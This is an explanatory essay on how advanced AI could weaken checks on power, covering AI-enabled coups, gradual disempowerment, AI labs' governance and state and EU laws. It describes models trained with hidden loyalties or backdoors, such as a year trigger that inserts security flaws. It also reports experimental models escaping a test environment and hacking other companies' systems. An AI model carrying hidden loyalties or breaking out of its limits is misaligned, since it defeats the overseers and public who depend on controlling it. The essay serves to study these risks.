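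## How could advanced AI weaken existing checks?

Every ruler depends on people who could refuse to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies, and workers and taxpayers who produce the money. No constitution lists this power to refuse as a check, but most other checks rely on it. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

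In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist politician, seized Berlin with several thousand soldiers. The army's leaders would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the capital's transport and power. Kapp gave up on the fifth day.

Rulers also need people to watch everybody else. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, plus many informers.

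### Coups with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report, begins with how coups work without AI. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that officers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won.

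Replacing only some of the people a ruler depends on can weaken this check. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, any one of whom could wreck it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems took over the work of fifteen of them, the chance that the remaining five go along would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This calculation assumes that the commanders decide independently, but real officers watch one another, so their decisions are linked.

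Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. The most overt is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey the president personally, and each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation. In 2024, the soldiers sent to South Korea's National Assembly moved slowly enough for 190 legislators to get inside. Armed drones would not hesitate like this unless their designers had made them refuse unlawful orders. However, an army of drones takes years to buy and build, which gives a legislature time to set conditions before it pays.

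The legislature would get no such warning if a model had a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to the model's training could make it secretly serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually install a system that obeyed someone outside the chain of command.

Experiments suggest that AI models can be trained to hide harmful behaviour or objectives, but that these can be detected. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later Anthropic exercise, four teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded,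 while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. An army that buys an AI system without access to its internal workings or training data would be in the fourth team's position.

The last route is exclusive access to powerful systems. A few people inside a company or a government might control a model that is much better at hacking, planning or designing weapons than anyone else's. They could run thousands of copies, and nobody else may know. Employees can warn outsiders or refuse to help, but a company that automates its own research needs fewer employees.

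All of this assumes AI that can do most of the work of the people it replaces, including physical work. Harrington's remark that an army has a great belly and must be fed still partly applies, because drones need chips, electricity and spare parts. Whoever supplies these could gain some of the leverage that soldiers and taxpayers lose.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which nobody tries to seize power. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work and thought to function, which creates an incentive to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to miss because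 nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Workers spend their wages, and companies compete to supply what workers want. If AI does the work instead, workers lose that income unless governments find another way to distribute the money, and companies have less reason to care what former workers want.

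Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. A company that has people approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may go out of business. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI is about to make worthless, which speeds up the replacement. Companies that profit can then spend the money persuading politicians and the public to allow more of it. The state may also come to need its citizens less. In Machiavelli's account, the Roman senate made concessions to the plebs because it needed them as soldiers. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

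Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth but lose their share of economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth would look excellent in the relative version, so voters might see little to complain about.

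Advanced AI could shift power without anyone breaking the law, which the usual checks would have trouble stopping. A legislature can impeach a president who sends troops into a courthouse, but impeachment is no remedy when ten thousand companies each lawfully replace their accountants with AI.

Oil states are a rough comparison, because their revenue can also depend very little on most citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has remained one. Pensioners have a lot of political influence even though most have stopped working. These cases suggest that votes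 and laws can remain effective long after the economic need for people's work has gone. But they are only partial tests, because all these governments needed human soldiers and officials, and pensioners vote in countries that depend on other people's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, questions their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, new governments or a collapse in the demand that pays for AI, and any of these could slow AI's development. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because pressure from one part of society spreads to the others. They also concede that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

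### A lead of a few months

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power across the whole economy. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, considers how that power might end up with a single company. Cotra starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers with AI exploit them. Auditors may soon need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies may soon need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI.

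This is tolerable while several companies sell systems of similar quality, because a customer can use one company's model to check another's. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. But if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability. At some point no other system might be good enough to defend against the leader's, and people might have to rely on that same system for protection (Cotra's example is Claude).

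The company could then sell its system to the police and the army while training it to obey the chief executive. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Cotra stresses that all this depends on how fast AI improves once it takes over the research. She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company.

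The effect of speed is easy to calculate. If ability doubles every D months and one company is L months ahead, the leader's advantage is

2^(L/D).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's main measure of AI ability is doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how large a three-month lead would be at this rate and at two faster, hypothetical rates.

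| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 6.5 | about 90 times |

This comparison uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the second-best company's model can manage tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. If time horizons keep doubling at today's rate, the leader's model could manage tasks of about nine working days. If they doubled every two weeks, it could manage tasks of nearly two working years, about 90 times as long as the second-best model's. At today's rate, a company would need a lead of almost two years to get that far ahead.

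A company whose model has a time horizon 1.8 times as long as another's is not 1.8 times as powerful, because time horizons don't measure how many copies of a model a company can afford to run or whether it has factories, weapons or allies in government. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard here, because someone who attempts a coup usually gets only one try, whereas a programmer can check the model's work and try again.

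The measure also rests mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Outwitting a government would take a great deal of this kind of judgement.

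A doubling time of two weeks would mean progress nearly eight times as fast as now. There is evidence of some acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that, on a different measure of ability, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

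Cotra reasons that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so to double overall progress, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses about ten times, allowing for discoveries getting harder.

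If such gains lead to further gains, doubling times could soon become very short, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year. But in the same simple model, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up if computing power for experiments stays fixed. Finding better algorithms eight times as fast would therefore take 64 times the labour, even before discoveries get harder. Nobody yet knows whether AI will supply labour faster than the need for it grows.

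Outsiders are poorly placed to find out whether one AI company is pulling away from its competitors. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers, is understandable, but a government trying to decide whether one company was pulling away would need those details.

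### Presidents and chief executives

If a small group did take control, it would probably include a head of government, according to estimates Forethought published on 26 November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and such a group takes control is about 12%.

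The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, but companies also matter in the rest, since the second of the two largest routes requires a company's help.

A company's leader who tried to seize power would first have to overcome the government, which can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government already commands the army, the police and the intelligence services, and most people are used to obeying the government. A head of government could also order AI systems for the armed forces openly. Courts and legislatures are supposed to object, but they rely largely on the executive to enforce their decisions.

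Heads of government have also had trouble controlling their own staff. An American president has around two million civilian employees and cannot read all their files or check whether they are delaying orders. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that such human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI eliminates them. A president with an AI system in every office could find each delayed order within minutes. That would help get pensions paid on time, but it would be dangerous if an official was delaying an illegal order.

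The percentages are largely the judgement of one author, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. The ranking of heads of government above company leaders deserves more confidence than any of the numbers, because it rests on a difference in starting positions that anyone can examine. The case for that ranking would be weaker in a small country that buys its AI from abroad, because its government could not send the police to the company's headquarters.

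The 23% also depends on the cut-off of 25 people. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* instead bases its definition on whether a small group could severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. A ruling party whose five thousand leading members shared real power might meet that definition but would not count towards the 23%.

### Who would resist?

There is a strong case that governments can stop a frontier AI company today, because it needs large data centres, a great deal of electricity, bank accounts and staff, and police can reach all of these. But a data centre uses much the same electricity whether it is testing a chatbot or designing a weapon, so a government could learn too late that it should step in. It could also hesitate because its own defences run on the company's systems, much as the American Defense Department twice tried to protect AT&T. Cotra's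 scenario is most dangerous when progress is fast enough to bring both problems at once.

Nearly everyone would lose if a few people took control, including most generals, billionaires and foreign governments. Power is also widely spread now. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns 1% of the world's income. Anyone who tried to take control would therefore face many opponents with money, weapons or legal authority and good reason to use them.

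These opponents would still have to act together in time. An official who would be worse off under a dictator may still benefit from keeping quiet now, especially if the would-be dictator looks likely to win. If power concentrates gradually, there may never be a clear moment to resist. 80,000 Hours also warns that concentrated power would probably reinforce itself, since those who held it could use their advantage in AI to secure it.

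AI could make resistance easier as well. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could have AI agents check whether the evidence supports a politician's claims and whether the politician said something different last year. Most people currently lack the time and expertise to do this. Page's darker scenario resembles George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state needs people to watch citizens through their television screens. AI could do much of that work.

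Overseers such as legislatures and courts may gain more from AI than individual citizens do. They work at human speed, and an executive with AI could act faster than they can review its actions. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. *Liberty by Design* similarly argues that new laws will not restrain an executive with superintelligence unless legislatures and courts can use AI to expand their oversight. A parliamentary committee that now reads a sample of defence contracts could use AI to read them all and flag suspicious clauses.

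That would greatly improve the committee's information, but a working check needs more than information. The ministry could refuse to hand over the contracts, and a committee controlled by the president's party might not ask for them. If the committee did ask and found something illegal, it would still need the power to stop the payments, and the people or systems that make them would have to obey.

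## Can AI companies be checked from within?

Directors and employees usually know what an AI company is doing long before a government does. Some AI companies have tried to use this knowledge by giving a separate body power over the chief executive. Such a body has to meet the same five conditions as a check on a president: the power to block an act, a motive to use that power, information, independence in appointment and pay, and a way to survive retaliation.

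### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Four years later it set up a company to attract investors, but the non-profit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, signed the letter too. Three of the four then left the board.

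The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and a motive for doing so, and three of the four owned no shares in the company. But their information was poor. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Retaliation defeated them, because if the staff followed Altman, the directors would be governing a company without employees. They also gave the staff almost no explanation, so few employees had reason to take their side.

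### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. Former employees objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, and OpenAI dropped it in May 2025. That October it completed a restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

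The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release. This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because the committee can stop one dangerous product without starting a fight over who runs the company. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that the company's directors would consider only its mission on safety questions.

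The Foundation's main weakness as a check on the company is its lack of independence. When the restructuring took effect, all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Directors who voted to overrule the company would therefore mostly be overruling a board they sat on. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking new funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its stake would be worth about $360 billion at that valuation, and blocking a profitable model would put some of that at risk.

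That same month *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed security warnings from their staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee's power to halt releases is of little use if such warnings don't reach it. Basu also reports that Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that Altman expects public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

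### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to people with no financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a single Class T share that pays nothing but lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they had filled four of their five seats by late October. The four trustees are the health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

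*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies its trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick. However, the company's charter required it to notify the Trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

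At the start of October, the Trust's appointees were not a majority of Anthropic's board. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, because a director had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and a representative of investors. On loops's reading of the charter, the chief executive breaks ties, so he would have won a vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed him and the other two supported him. The trustees could have gained a majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

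Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a way for a large enough majority of shareholders to amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. There is a sensible reason for such a provision, since trustees choose their own successors and no one could otherwise remove them if they became incompetent. But a critical post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The size of the required majority matters a great deal, but the trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026.

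Just before Anthropic completes its share offering, it will issue one Class F share to a company that belongs to seven of its founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes. If the founders cannot form a majority, the votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold shares with no vote, which limits their ability to put pressure on the company by voting.

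Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, will get shares that let them vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust therefore remains a check only if the employees do not side with management against it, and almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with management in 2023. This arrangement is still better than letting the founders overrule the Trust by themselves. If the trustees dismissed Amodei and could show the staff why, the founders might not get the votes they needed.

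Nobody knows whether the trustees would go that far. The Trust looks to Mowshowitz like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing if delaying a model costs the company money, so they have one less reason to approve it. But they would also need to be convinced enough of the danger to defy the people who know most about it.

### Founders whom nobody can outvote

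At several rival companies, no separate body can overrule the founder. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, but nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares that the public buys carry one. If everyone else held one-vote shares, his part of the vote would be

(10 × 13) / (10 × 13 + 87) = 130 / 217,

or about 60%. That is close to the figure of over 60% in Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

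The directors of these companies can legally dismiss the chief executive. But a director who voted to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg would be opposing the person who decides whether Meta's directors keep their seats. The Virginia judges who depended on the legislature for their pay were in much the same position.

Founders defend special shares as protection against impatient investors, and the argument has some force, because a founder with 60% of the votes can delay a profitable model for a year without fear of dismissal. But that founder can also release a dangerous model, and the directors cannot stop either decision. For a republican like Pettit, such a founder is another kindly master, because both decisions depend on what the founder happens to want.

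Investors have had little reason to resist giving founders special votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, though this may be because successful founders are better placed to demand special votes. State law has also moved in founders' favour. Renta describes how Delaware made it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over deals that benefit themselves, after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies to other states.

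### A court for Facebook posts

Meta has one unusual internal check, the Oversight Board, which works much like a court and began hearing cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta has promised to obey the Board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to but can reject.

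Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back or dismiss a member over a ruling, so the Board is more independent than most company committees. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta can then decide whether to provide more.

The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump return in early 2023. Waldron would recognise the principle behind the Board's objection, that whoever punishes should apply an existing rule.

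The Board's access to information has been a weakness. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. Much of what the public knows about the programme came from Frances Haugen, an employee who copied internal documents.

Meta has also acted on many of the Board's recommendations, but it still writes the rules. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosened Meta's rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board called the changes hasty, but it could not reverse them. The Board resembles the magistrate in the bread example, who must apply whatever the council enacts. Its cases are about posts, so it has no power to stop Meta from training or releasing an AI model.

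### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump at the White House, and their companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, outlines its four points. Between them, they call for:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned;
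- oversight staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems;
- assessments by outside evaluators;
- an independent committee at board level that reviews reports on how the controls are working.

Nobody announced any means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared it to a constitution.

Madison would have called the agreement a parchment barrier. The staff and evaluators can supply information, which is a gain, and the committee can ask awkward questions. But the published outline gives none of them the right to stop a release, and it states no penalty for a company that ignores the agreement. The committee's independence would also vary greatly between signatories, because directors depend on whoever can replace them.

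| Signatory | Who can replace most of the directors |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google | Page and Brin, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders, with one vote per share |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |
| xAI | Musk |

A committee at OpenAI could build on its Foundation's existing power to halt releases. At Meta, Zuckerberg could use the next annual meeting to replace the members of a committee that displeased him.

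The signatories presented the joint commitment as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start," and Amodei, who has campaigned for the industry to slow down, also called it only a start. The document refers to possible future laws or regulations, and a later law could make the same audits compulsory. A public promise also gives employees and journalists a definite standard to measure a company against. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment positive in many ways but noted that questions remained.

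This is a reasonable case, but the industry has made such a start before. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Four of them also signed the new agreement or belong to groups that did. AT&T's 1913 promise is also a warning, because it helped the company avoid stricter treatment and regulators then let most of it lapse. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the new agreement as an achievement in itself, and Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. If the agreement makes Congress feel less need to act, the companies could end up with fewer limits than they would have had without it.

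### Employees as a check

Employees have stopped companies from doing things that directors and shareholders accepted. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google needed these employees, and its competitors were eager to hire them.

Employees' leverage over a company works only when they want to use it, and they can use it to support or oppose restraints on the company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to defeat a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive, Sam Altman. They may have been right about Altman, but they also stood to lose a great deal of money if he didn't return. Google's employees have since had less success. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud computing contract with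 Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

An employee who cannot stop a project can still tell outsiders about it. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical account of Anthropic, Anthropic also used concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI.

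Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees who report dangers at frontier AI companies. A company may not punish employees who work on its most serious safety risks for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger they have reasonable cause to believe exists. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But an engineer who works on something else and discovers a secret project may not be protected. Legal remedies are also slow, and few people want to be known in a small industry for suing their employer.

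Automation could weaken both kinds of leverage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that can do more of its research without people has less to fear from a walkout like the one that brought Altman back.

It also has fewer potential witnesses. Suppose that each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

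1 − 0.98ⁿ.

With 100 people that is about 87%, and with 10 about 18%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a small team would still be much easier to keep quiet.

While a company still needs its researchers, they could use that leverage to secure more lasting protection, such as a right to take safety warnings directly to the directors. They would have less leverage once the company could manage without most of them.

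## What outside checks can law and AI systems themselves supply?

An AI company that writes its own safety rules, tests its own models and decides whether it has broken the rules does three jobs that Waldron's stages would divide among a lawmaker, an inspector and a judge. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 leaves companies close to this position. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Görgen also describes a plan by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a joint standards body that would define how companies report incidents. Each company might want the others to report honestly, but all three would gain from a rule that lets them report little.

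### Who writes, who tests and who judges?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can sue, and a court decides the case.

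The judging is therefore public, but the company still writes most of the rules. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the use of outside testers, without specifying what the company must do about them. The more careful company takes the greater legal risk, because a company that promises three months of outside testing breaks the law if it allows only two, while one that promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate" can hardly break it. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

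*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be useless, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design the precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report accepts that California needs to get better at checking this evidence. Experts who could do so are in demand. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

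California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover its first big case. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. California said the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

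Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) records that one had a section on independent audits. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the July incident.

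New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says it requires the same frameworks as California's law, so companies will again write most of their own rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a state office that can add reporting requirements and charge the companies for its costs. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the two states define an incident the same way, so the July incident might not have been reported to New York either. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version, like California's, leaves out the audits in earlier drafts.

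The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power to test models. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote a code of practice after consulting companies and many others. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

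| | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act, most capable models (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules? | The company, on subjects the legislature chose | The same, but a state office can add reporting rules | EU legislators set the duties, experts wrote the code, and the company fills in the details |
| Who tests compliance? | The company, and outsiders if its framework provides for them | The same | The company, outside evaluators in many cases, and the Commission if it chooses |
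| Who judges breaches? | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The maximum European fine for that company would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also examine a model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it, which gives the Commission a power to block. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, even though such a model could give the company the largest secret advantage.

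### Taking OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, without relying on the state's new reporting rules. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and tested models without adequate monitoring even though it knew they were dangerous. OpenAI has said that it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

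OpenAI had already told Bonta's investigators that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company otherwise answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over more and can punish a refusal as contempt of court.

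The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If it proved 80 violations each against OpenAI's company and its foundation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on advertising. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading materials. The orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money, since a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests models and punish it for disobeying.

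Other states have concentrated on harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, including product liability and negligence. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which could affect decisions more than a fine that shareholders pay. In October eight more states accused OpenAI of endangering children and misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless developers could show that the models were aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it already had protections for young users and would work with the states.

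States can win large sums by suing technology companies. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

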